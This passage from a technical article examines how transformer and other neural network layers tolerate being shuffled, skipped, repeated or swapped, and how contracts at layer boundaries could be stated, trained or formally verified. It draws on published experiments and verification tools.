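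However, the layers' outputs might not depend much on that input. A layer that adds nearly the same vector whatever its input would help in any position. Mean ablation of the middle layers would be a useful control. If the shuffled model did better than the ablated one, the layers would have to be using the activations correctly in their new positions.

### Why mathematics suffers most

In most of the variants Sun and colleagues tested, scores fell most on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and ARC (science exam questions). They fell less on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test common sense. The group suggest that reasoning depends on the order of operations within a single pass through the model, and that answering common-sense questions depends on it less.

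One of their examples asks for the total cost of three sets of clothes. With just three of its 32 layers running in parallel, Llama 2 set up the calculation correctly and got every product wrong:

| Step | Intact model | Three layers in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 16.50 | 49.50 | 50.50 |
| 3 × 22.50 | 67.50 | 70.50 |
| 3 × 42 | 126 | 142 |
| Total | 243 | 192.50 |

It also made a mistake in adding its own wrong products, whose correct sum is 263. The example is consistent with the group's explanation, because a multiplication takes several dependent steps and the model must finish it within a few tokens. But it is a single example, and GSM8K also requires a written solution, which is easier to disrupt than the choice between options in HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

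The answer format can't explain everything, because ARC is also multiple-choice. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* provides further evidence from a task in which the model reads assignments such as a = 3, b = 8, c = a and must choose the value of c. Swapping groups of layers generally reduced accuracy more on this task than on predicting the last word of a passage. The assignment task clearly depends on order. If one layer determines that c equals a and a later layer looks up the value of a, the later layer needs the earlier layer's output.

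### Why copies of one layer do so much damage

Performance collapsed when Sun and colleagues replaced the middle layers with copies of the centre layer. They infer that the middle layers do different work, since replacing redundant layers this way should have been no worse than skipping them. The inference is sound, but the size of the collapse also depends on how the layers' updates add up.

Suppose again that M layers normally add perpendicular updates of length 1. Skipping them leaves the stream √M away from its normal value. Replacing them with M copies of one of them, each adding the same update, moves the stream M units in one direction and none in the others, which leaves it √(M(M − 1)) away. For ten layers, the distances are 3.2 for skipping and 9.5 for copying. A residual layer adds its update again each time it runs, unlike the sorting routine, which leaves an already sorted list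 unchanged.

Real copies won't write exactly the same update each time, since each one changes the next one's input. But Sun and colleagues found the predicted pattern when they skipped five layers of Llama 2 or replaced them with copies of the centre layer. When the layers were skipped, the similarities between boundaries were much like those in the intact model. When they were replaced, the activations drifted away from each other, and their variance rose sharply in the last two layers. So A does not extend very far, at least in this direction.

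A milder form of repetition keeps every original layer and runs some of them an extra time. This did not help Llama 2 either, which performed worse than the intact model when layers were repeated two or three times. Some other models do benefit, possibly because their training began with copied layers.

### Models grown from copied layers

*From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis et al., 2026) studies two kinds of model that build repetition into training. A looped model runs a few layers several times with the same weights. A depth-grown model starts training with four layers. At intervals, the experimenter inserts exact copies of four existing layers in the middle, and training continues until the copies differ. The two growing methods are MIDAS, which copies the middle block of four layers, and LIDAS, which copies the four layers around the exact midpoint.

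The table compares models with 24 layers of computation and the width of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. "Reasoning primitives" are small synthetic tasks, such as copying words and following assignments:

| Model | Different layers stored | Reasoning primitives | Maths word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 34.6% | 13.6% |
| Grown with MIDAS | 24 | 40.9% | 15.9% |
| Grown with LIDAS | 24 | 48.0% | 18.2% |
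| Looped: 4 layers, run 6 times | 4 | 33.8% | 3.4% |
| Looped in the middle: 4 layers, then 4 run 4 times, then 4 | 12 | 39.9% | 6.9% |

Kapl and colleagues then repeated a block of four middle layers in the finished models, without further training. With the best choice of block and number of passes, this raised the accuracy of grown models by up to a factor of two on one copying task, where the model sees a list of words, then part of it again, and has to choose the next word. Gains on some other tasks were smaller, and the ordinary model rarely benefited. The first extra pass brought the largest gain. Two extra passes usually gave the highest accuracy, and more than two often reduced it.

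Unlike in Sun and colleagues' middle repeat, every layer stayed in place. The repeated unit also contained four layers with different roles, so the extra updates didn't all accumulate in one direction. Finally, the models had grown from copies of such blocks, so a middle block normally receives the output of a similar block, and a second pass gives it nearly its usual input.

Experiments on order support this account. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* reports the effects of swapping neighbouring groups of one, two, four or eight layers. The ordinary model tolerated swaps of single layers but deteriorated quickly as the groups got longer, and swapping groups of eight in the middle reduced its performance to chance. Grown models lost little when the groups had up to four layers and stayed above chance at eight. But reversing four consecutive layers hurt the grown models more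 than swapping groups did, most of all when the reversal crossed from one block into the next.

Distance from the trained position can't be what matters most, because swapping two groups of four moves each layer four places, while reversing four layers moves none of them more than three. Each layer seems to have a role within its block. For example, the third layer of each MIDAS block drew directly on nearly all earlier layers, and skipping the second layer disturbed the third most. A grown model therefore comes closest to having interfaces at the boundaries between blocks, and the requirements inside blocks are much stricter.

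Training forces the block in a fully looped model to accept its own output, so the boundaries between passes must share a format. Yet swapping single layers damaged this model more than any other that Kapl and colleagues tested, because training doesn't require the boundaries within the block to share a format. The model that looped only its middle layers tolerated swaps about as well as the ordinary and grown models. Its separate first and last layers probably help because they convert word embeddings and prepare the final output, so the repeated block doesn't have to.

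### How much training the copies need

All of these growing methods train the copied layers further. In the published schedule for the 24-layer models, about 39% of all training steps come after the last duplication. The feed-forward weights of different blocks remain similar in grown models, but have almost no similarity in ordinary ones. Depth up-scaling, the method behind SOLAR 10.7B, is also a growing method, since it initialises the added layers with copies of existing ones.

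An ordinary model can learn to use an extra pass with less training. Kapl and colleagues ran layers 9 to 12 twice during the last 15% of pretraining, on a mixture with more mathematics. Compared with training on the same mixture without the extra pass, this raised GSM8K accuracy from 10.6% to 12.6% for the ordinary model and from 13.3% to 17.4% for the grown LIDAS model. The LIDAS model's larger gain suggests that it was better prepared for repetition, although both results come from single training runs.

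### How the test changes the verdict on redundancy

Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, measured the effects of substitution and reordering on the same pairs of layers. "Replacement" overwrites one layer with a copy of the other, so only one layer's computation remains. "Interchange" swaps the two layers' positions, so both still run. For each operation, Garcia measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the intact and altered models. Either layer can replace the other, so Garcia used the larger of the two divergences for replacement.

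Swapping two layers should change the output less when their updates are small, for the same reason that reordering layers changes it less than deleting them. In the example with f and g, swapping the two changes the output by 0.022, while replacing g with a copy of f changes it by 0.132 and replacing f with a copy of g changes it by 0.146.

The pretrained models mostly fit this expectation. For layers 25 and 26 of Qwen3-8B (counting from 0), the interchange distance was 0.056 and the replacement distance was 0.334. Garcia writes that interchange was never worse than replacement in any tested pair, but this can't be true of all the experiments, because the ratio of interchange distance to replacement distance averaged more than 1 in several small models trained from scratch.

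The gap between the distances also grew during training. In Pythia 1.4B, it averaged 0.03 with random weights and 0.40 at the end of training. The median at the end was only 0.07, so a minority of pairs accounted for most of the increase. Training therefore made some neighbouring layers much harder to substitute for each other than to reorder, as one would expect if layers share a space and specialise within it.

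A third test, merging two layers by averaging their weights, can contradict both. Layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium had the smallest replacement distance of all 276 pairs, and deleting layer 5 raised perplexity by only 5.1%, but merging the two raised it by 677%. Averaging two layers can destroy what both compute if their neurons are arranged differently, as with the two-neuron networks P and Q.

Garcia then used the distances to choose layers for deletion. The table shows how much perplexity rose after three deletions. SLEB is a method that measures the effect of each deletion on sample text and measures again before choosing the next layer:

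| How the three layers were chosen | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange, restricted to layers 15–21 | 10.2% | not tested |
| Interchange, spread out | 15.3% | not tested |
| Interchange, standard choice | not tested | 40.3% |
| Replacement | 48.1% | 39.1% |
| SLEB | 11.2% | 28.3% |
| Block Influence | 20.3% | 489.5% |
| One random selection | 17.2% | 40.4% |

Deletion guided by replacement did far more damage than deletion guided by interchange on Qwen, but the two did equal damage on Llama. Garcia links this difference to the replacement distances, which were at least 0.10 for every tested pair in Qwen but below 0.05 for 27 of Llama's 31 neighbouring pairs. Garcia recommends measuring both distances on the model in question before removing any layers, since neither its architecture nor results from another model predict the outcome.

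That advice is sensible, but the evidence for using interchange distance to guide deletion is weaker than the headline factor of 4.7 on Qwen suggests. That figure uses the restricted selection, and with the spread-out selection it falls to 3.1. On Llama, neither distance beat the random selection by a meaningful margin. In a separate test on Qwen, replacement distance predicted the damage from deleting single layers better than interchange distance did (rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.62). The procedure that turns distances into deletions must therefore account for part of the difference. For example, the closest pair under replacement was layers 15 and 17, and layer 17 was the best single deletion in the comparison, but the replacement-guided procedure deleted layer 32 first.

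Being able to swap two layers harmlessly also doesn't guarantee that removing the one with the smaller update will do limited damage. Garcia argues that it does, because a harmless swap means each layer contributes almost independently of the other. But the layers' effects on each other can be large and still cancel in a swap. And an independent layer may still do something essential, just as removing duplicates from a list doesn't depend on sorting it but still has to happen.

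The experiments also show that similar activations are a poor predictor of whether layers are interchangeable. CKA ranked layer 7 of Qwen as the most redundant, but deleting it raised perplexity by 9.6%. Interchange, Block Influence and SLEB all ranked layer 17 as the most redundant, and deleting it raised perplexity by 2.5%.

### Reordering a model for tables

Language models may tolerate reordering better than some other transformers. *When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied TabPFN-3, which predicts a category for each new row of a table from labelled example rows, without training on that table. The activations at the boundaries between the middle layers of its 24-layer main stack are highly similar by both CKA and cosine similarity, as in Llama 2.

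The group changed the order of the stack and measured average accuracy on 60 datasets:

| Order of the layers | Accuracy | Datasets where the trained order did better |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.806 | – |
| Shuffled | 0.650 | 58 of 60 |
| Reversed | 0.682 | 56 of 60 |

On a different selection of datasets, Gong and colleagues applied the model's own output step after only three of the 24 layers, and accuracy was 0.804, compared with 0.874 at full depth. Leaving out 21 layers thus lowered accuracy by 7 points, while running all of them in a shuffled order lowered it by nearly 16. Layers in the wrong position therefore seem to do active harm in TabPFN-3. Sun and colleagues found the opposite ranking in Llama 2, which performed better with shuffled layers than with missing ones.

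Running a single layer repeatedly in place of the full sequence lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on average over ten datasets. This drop is also smaller than the one from shuffling, though again the datasets differ. Accuracy fell by 20 to 31 points on three of the ten datasets and by an average of about 2 on the other seven. The model apparently needs little of its depth for many tables, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence of whether its layers are alike.

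The comparison with Llama 2 is not quite fair, because Sun and colleagues left the outer layers in place while Gong and colleagues reordered the whole stack. The last few layers of TabPFN-3 change the activations far more than the middle ones, and normally compress them into fewer dimensions. A shuffle can put one of these layers near the start, where it may destroy information that the layers after it need. Shuffling only the middle layers would show whether their similar activations reflect a shared space or just small updates.

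## Stating, training and proving a contract for a layer boundary

A successful stitch, deletion or reordering shows that a network's upper layers can work with some activations other than their usual ones. To replace the lower layers without repeating the experiment each time, an engineer would also need a description of the allowed activations, a guarantee about the output, and evidence that the guarantee holds for every activation that fits the description. Some researchers look for such conditions in networks that are already trained, and others train networks from the start to have compatible or rearrangeable parts.

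### On and off neurons as preconditions

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) studies networks whose neurons output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant. A neuron is "on" if its output is above zero and "off" otherwise. A pattern specifies the state of some neurons in a layer and leaves the others free. If every input that produces the pattern also produces a certain output, such as a particular category, the pattern is a precondition for that output.

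One of their examples takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its first hidden layer computes

v₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and v₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

and its second computes

w₁ = max(0, 0.5v₁ − 0.2v₂) and w₂ = max(0, 0.1v₂ − 0.5v₁).

The network outputs category 1 if w₁ is larger than w₂. Suppose v₁ is on and v₂ is off. Then w₁ is 0.5v₁, which is above zero, and w₂ is 0, so the network must output category 1.

This pattern covers only part of A, the set of activations on which the upper layers give the right result. The upper layers choose category 1 exactly when v₁ > 0.4v₂. The input (1, 0) gives v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 1, which meets this condition, while (4, 3) gives v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 7, which does not. Both neurons are on for both inputs, so no on/off pattern can include one input and exclude the other.

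To find patterns in larger networks, Gopinath and colleagues run the network on many inputs and record which neurons in a layer are on. They then train a decision tree to predict the output property from these states. Each path through the tree is a candidate pattern, and they keep the paths with no exceptions in the data. The solver Reluplex then searches all possible inputs for a counterexample. If it finds one, they fix the states of more neurons and try again, and they discard the pattern if even the strictest version fails.

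As they define it, a precondition covers every input to the original network, not every activation that fits the pattern. The proof doesn't have to cover any fitting activations that the original lower layers can't produce. Another network's lower layers might produce them, so a contract for replacing the lower layers would need a proof about the upper layers alone.

### Splitting a proof at a layer

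Gopinath and colleagues shorten proofs by using a pattern as the condition at the boundary in the assume-guarantee rule. To show that every input in a region R leads to a certain output, they prove, using only the lower layers, that every input in R produces the pattern. They also prove that the pattern guarantees the output.

They tested it on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One version of the system uses 45 small networks, and they chose one with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The network receives the positions and speeds of two aircraft and gives one of five advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong left". At layer 5 they found a pattern for "clear of conflict" that matched 109,417 of their 384,221 recorded inputs, but they could prove only a stricter version of it.

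The group then tried to prove three properties, each requiring the network to output "clear of conflict" throughout a region of inputs. For one region, proving the two halves took 5 and 2 minutes, compared with 31 minutes for a direct proof. But the group had to fix the on/off states of 48 of the 50 neurons, which in Meyer's terms is a very demanding precondition. It leaves only four of the roughly 10¹⁵ possible combinations, although the neurons that are on can still take different values.

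No single pattern covered either of the other two regions. The layer 5 pattern matched 69% of the recorded inputs in one and 58% in the other. Gopinath and colleagues split these proofs into many cases and ran them in parallel. The longest job took 2 hours 10 minutes for one region, where the direct proof ran out of time after 12 hours, and 1 hour 30 minutes for the other, where the direct proof took about 5 hours. Part of this saving comes from running jobs in parallel. The cases also fixed neurons throughout the first five layers, so only the first proof gives a condition that someone could check at one boundary.

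### Attempts on larger networks

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, looked for patterns that cover as many inputs as possible. They started from a strict pattern shared by most training images of a category. They then removed one neuron at a time from the pattern, restoring it if the solver Marabou could no longer prove that the pattern guarantees the category. In a handwritten-digit network with four layers of 256 neurons, this reduced the pattern for "0" from 751 neurons to 480 and raised its coverage of test images of that digit from 71.5% to 98.8%.

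This is much better coverage than the usual proof that the answer stays the same in a small neighbourhood around a given image. Even the largest neighbourhoods used in a verification competition covered none of the test images. However, Geng and colleagues' patterns include neurons in all the hidden layers. A new lower part cannot guarantee in advance what the neurons above it will do, so these patterns are specifications for a whole network, not contracts for one boundary. The group also tried VGG-19, a much larger image classifier, and wrote that verifying such patterns at that size is "currently impossible".

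Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, turned the 2019 method into a tool that can also use numerical thresholds, such as "neuron 3 is above 0.7". They demonstrated it on a digit classifier with two convolutional layers followed by layers of 32 and 10 neurons. Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, but that rule concerns the ten neurons of the last layer, so hardly any computation remains after it. Marabou did not fully prove a rule for the digit 2 at the 32-neuron layer. After 20 minutes, it had ruled out six of the nine wrong answers and timed out on the other three.

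When a proof fails, Prophecy narrows the region and tries again, first to a single set of activations and then to a single image. The last attempt always succeeds because the network produces only one output for that image. A successful run may therefore prove almost nothing, so the size of the final region matters as much as the existence of a proof.

Gopinath and colleagues also extracted rules from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They used a layer with 263,168 activations and tried to predict whether CLIP would classify pictures of cars and trucks correctly. A rule based on six activations was right for every training image it covered but for only 67% of the test images it covered. The reported precision and recall imply that CLIP classified 100 test images correctly and misclassified 49, so the rule did no better than the base rate of 67%. With so many activations and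 so few images, some thresholds will fit the training data by chance. The group did not report a proof for these rules.

The computation needed for proofs limits all this work. *Learning to Split* (2025) explains that verifying networks with piecewise-linear neurons, such as those that output max(0, z), is NP-complete, so the running time can grow exponentially with network size. Each neuron can be on or off, and an exact solver may have to consider both cases for many neurons at once. Memory is another obstacle, which *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, by Duong, Shriver and colleagues, addresses by breaking verification into a sequence of smaller problems and refining the assumptions that connect them. Its slides describe current verifiers as able to handle small networks such as VGG. This need not contradict Geng and colleagues, because most verifiers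 check small neighbourhoods and a pattern covers a far larger region.

Small networks are still standard test cases. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) includes ACAS Xu and networks for digits, small photographs and traffic signs among its benchmarks. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) applies the contract to the whole network. It uses a language called Vehicle, in which a developer writes one specification. Vehicle translates it into a loss function for training, queries for Marabou, and code for a proof about the surrounding system. A developer could in principle write a similar specification for the upper layers alone, but would first have to know which activations to allow.

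### Training with missing or shuffled layers

Researchers can make a network's layers more tolerant during training instead of searching the finished network for a condition. Gao Huang and colleagues introduced stochastic depth in 2016, mainly to make very deep residual networks easier to train. In each training step, they skip a random selection of layers. At test time, they run every layer but multiply its update by the probability that it was kept during training, so a layer kept 80% of the time contributes 80% of its update.

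In 2019, Angela Fan, Edouard Grave and Armand Joulin proposed LayerDrop, which also drops whole layers of a transformer at random during training, to let users remove layers from the finished model without retraining it. During training, each layer sometimes receives activations from a lower boundary than usual, so training extends A towards those activations.

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2024), in *LayerShuffle*, vary the order instead. They start with a trained vision transformer of 12 layers and fine-tune it, running the layers in a new random order for each batch of images. Gradients flow back through the layers in the reverse of whatever order the batch used. The method needs no other change to training. These are the accuracies afterwards, compared with ordinary fine-tuning:

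| Model and dataset | Ordinary, original order | Ordinary, random order | LayerShuffle, original order | LayerShuffle, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 82.6% | 0.1% | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.1% | 76.6% | 66.6% |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 89.6% | 0.6% | 64.4% | 54.3% |
| DeiT-B, CIFAR-100 | 87.3% | 0.5% | 75.0% | 65.0% |

Shuffling all the layers reduced the ordinary models' accuracy to chance level. LayerShuffle restored most of the lost accuracy, but it lowered accuracy in the original order by 5 to 7 percentage points on ImageNet and 12 to 25 on CIFAR-100. The models can't have memorised the orders, because twelve layers have about 479 million possible orders and 20 passes through ImageNet in batches of 128 images would use only about 200,000.

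Freiberger and colleagues also removed layers at test time and compared LayerShuffle with a model fine-tuned using LayerDrop at a drop probability of 0.2. With nine layers left in their original order, both models were between 70% and 80% accurate, with LayerDrop slightly better. With three layers left, LayerShuffle's accuracy was about 18% and LayerDrop's was close to zero. LayerDrop's failure is unsurprising because, if training drops each layer independently, exactly nine of the 12 layers remain in about 24% of training steps, but exactly three remain in only about one step in 17,000.

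The LayerDrop model also failed when its layers ran in random order, however many layers remained. Its ability to work with missing layers therefore did not extend to reordered ones, although LayerShuffle models could handle some missing layers without having been trained with layers removed. Shuffling trains each layer on activations produced by many different combinations of layers, which probably cover much of the input it receives after other layers are deleted.

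Each LayerShuffle layer's output changed with its position, and its update was often largest near its original position, so the layers did not become interchangeable copies. Freiberger and colleagues conclude that the layers learn to make large updates when their input is familiar and small ones otherwise, in which case the residual connection passes the input on. If so, part of the robustness comes from misplaced layers doing less. This is a reasonable way to handle an unmet precondition, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining layers can complete the task.

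The LayerShuffle paper also trained a version in which each layer predicts its own position from its output, and the predictions were right 99.99% of the time. The paper takes this as evidence that a layer's position can be determined from its input alone. But training for correct predictions may have taught the layers to leave marks in their outputs that later layers can count. The changes in output under ordinary LayerShuffle are better evidence that layers adapt to their position.

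### Training parts to fit together

Separately trained networks normally need a stitching layer to connect their parts, but Gygli, Uijlings and Ferrari (2020), in *Towards Reusable Network Components by Learning Compatible Representations*, trained parts that don't need one. They split a 56-layer residual network into lower and upper parts. They trained one copy on CIFAR-10 and another on STL-10, a similar dataset that shares nine of its ten categories, then exchanged the upper parts.

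They tried three ways to make the parts compatible. The simplest was to start both networks from the same random weights. They also gave the two networks a shared auxiliary head, an extra upper part that both lower parts had to work with during training. In one version the shared head predicted how far the experimenters had rotated an image, and in the other it identified the categories common to both datasets. These are the average accuracies after the exchange, with no further training:

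| How the networks trained | Accuracy after exchange |
|---|---|
| Independently | 10.6% |
| Same starting weights | 25.1% |
| Shared rotation head | 50.1% |
| Shared category head | 65.8% |
| All three methods | 76.7% |
| Intact networks, for comparison | 85.6% |

Making the networks compatible did not reduce accuracy on the original tasks, which was 86.3% with all three methods. When both networks trained on CIFAR-10, several combinations of methods allowed an exchange with no loss, so the difference between the two datasets probably explains much of the remaining gap.

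Gygli and colleagues normalised the networks' activations using the mean and variance of each test batch instead of values stored during training. This acts as a small adapter, shifting and rescaling each channel to suit the new combination. It does much less than a stitching layer, but it means the parts don't fit together entirely unaided.

The method also works if the second network trains later. Gygli and colleagues trained one network with both auxiliary heads, froze the heads, and trained the other network to work with them. Accuracy after the exchange was 72.7%. The frozen heads act as a published standard, because anyone can train a new lower part against them without access to the first network's data. An engineer can also test whether a part meets the standard by measuring how well the heads perform on its activations.

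They used a similar arrangement to update one part without changing the others. They first trained three lower parts with different architectures on five CIFAR-10 categories, with one shared upper part. They then froze one lower part and trained the upper part on all ten categories with only that lower part attached. When attached to the other two lower parts, the updated upper part reached 91.7% and 91.6% accuracy, compared with 94.6% and 93.3% for networks trained in full. This is close to what engineers want from an interface, because the upper part worked with lower parts that were not used in its update.

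Adding compatibility later is harder. When the networks started from different pretrained weights, accuracy after the exchange fell from 50.1% to 19.7% with the rotation head and from 65.8% to 52.3% with the category head. Starting from the same pretrained weights gave 74.3% without any shared head, which again shows that starting from shared weights helps.

### What a sampled test can guarantee

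These training methods supply a format that parts can share, but the evidence for it is still average accuracy on a test set. Suppose a tester runs a modified network on 10,000 independently sampled inputs and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^10,000.

Setting the probability of seeing no failures to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.0003. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. In a system that handles a million inputs a day, this still allows up to about 300 daily failures. Bounding the rate at one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

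The bound holds only for inputs sampled in the same way as the test inputs. Replacing the sender in a stitched network changes which activations arrive at the boundary, so a test with one sender gives no bound for another. A test on photographs would also include nothing like the clustered noise that worked in stitching experiments.

The assume-guarantee rule has a statistical version. If the lower part's activations fall outside the described set for at most a fraction a of inputs, and the upper part fails on at most a fraction b of the inputs whose activations fall inside it, the whole network fails on at most a fraction a + b of inputs. But b depends on the activations this particular lower part produces, so replacing the lower part means measuring b again. A proof about the upper part alone would remain valid.

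### Why worst-case bounds are often too loose

A worst-case bound does not depend on sampling and takes much less computation than an exact proof. Suppose the activations at a boundary differ from their usual values by a vector of length 1, and each residual layer's update changes by at most 0.1 times the length of the disturbance it receives. The residual connection passes the disturbance on unchanged and the update can add another tenth, so the disturbance grows by a factor of at most 1.1 per layer. After 32 layers, its length is at most 1.1³², or about 21.

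Reaching this limit would require every layer to push the disturbance further in its own direction. The same limit of 0.1 per layer also allows much milder results:

| Direction of each update's change | Factor per layer | Factor after 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Along the disturbance | 1.1 | 21 |
| At right angles to it | 1.005 | 1.17 |
| Against it | 0.9 | 0.03 |

Suppose the final answer stays correct as long as the disturbance at the top is shorter than 1. The worst-case bound guarantees a correct answer only for disturbances shorter than about 0.05 at the bottom. If the changes were at right angles, disturbances of up to 0.85 at the bottom would be harmless. A contract based on the bound would be safe, but it would reject most of the replacements that work.

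The bound is useless for more sensitive layers. If each update could change by as much as the disturbance itself, the disturbance could grow by a factor of 2³², or about four billion, over 32 layers. In the layer deletions on OLMo-2 7B, the missing update averaged 0.39 times the size of the residual stream. Even the milder factor of 21 would allow that disturbance to grow to eight times the size of the stream, enough to produce any answer, but most top predictions stayed the same.

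### When a statistical contract is enough

For large networks, where proof may be infeasible, Gopinath and colleagues' 2019 paper suggests a probabilistic guarantee, in which inputs that produce the pattern lead to the desired output with at least a chosen probability. They applied the idea to an eight-layer digit classifier by keeping the patterns that were accurate enough on 5,000 validation images. If an image produced one of these patterns at an intermediate layer, the program returned the category at once. Otherwise it ran the remaining layers.

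With a threshold of 98%, this saved 22% of the running time and reduced accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%, which raised the number of errors per 10,000 images from 57 to 97. That might be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs but not for reading cheques at a bank.

Unlike ordinary layer boundaries, the design also has the program check the condition for each image and fall back on the full network if it isn't met. An engineer could protect a replaced layer in the same way, provided the check takes little compute and the original layers are still available. This would limit the harm from activations outside the described set, but it wouldn't catch errors inside the set.

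Statistical evidence is much weaker when failures are very harmful or when someone is trying to cause them. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) argues that testing isn't enough for autonomous driving and medicine, but acknowledges that formal verification is slow. A failure rate of 0.03% on randomly sampled inputs provides little protection against an attacker who can find the failures by searching.

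Unproved patterns may still help to detect attacks. Geng and colleagues selected some images and generated 100 adversarial versions of each for VGG-19, and none matched their patterns. But each pattern covered only about 40% of the training images in its category, so a system that relied on it would also reject many ordinary images. The attacks they describe were standard ones, designed to change the network's answer. An attacker who knew about the check could also search for images that produce the approved pattern.
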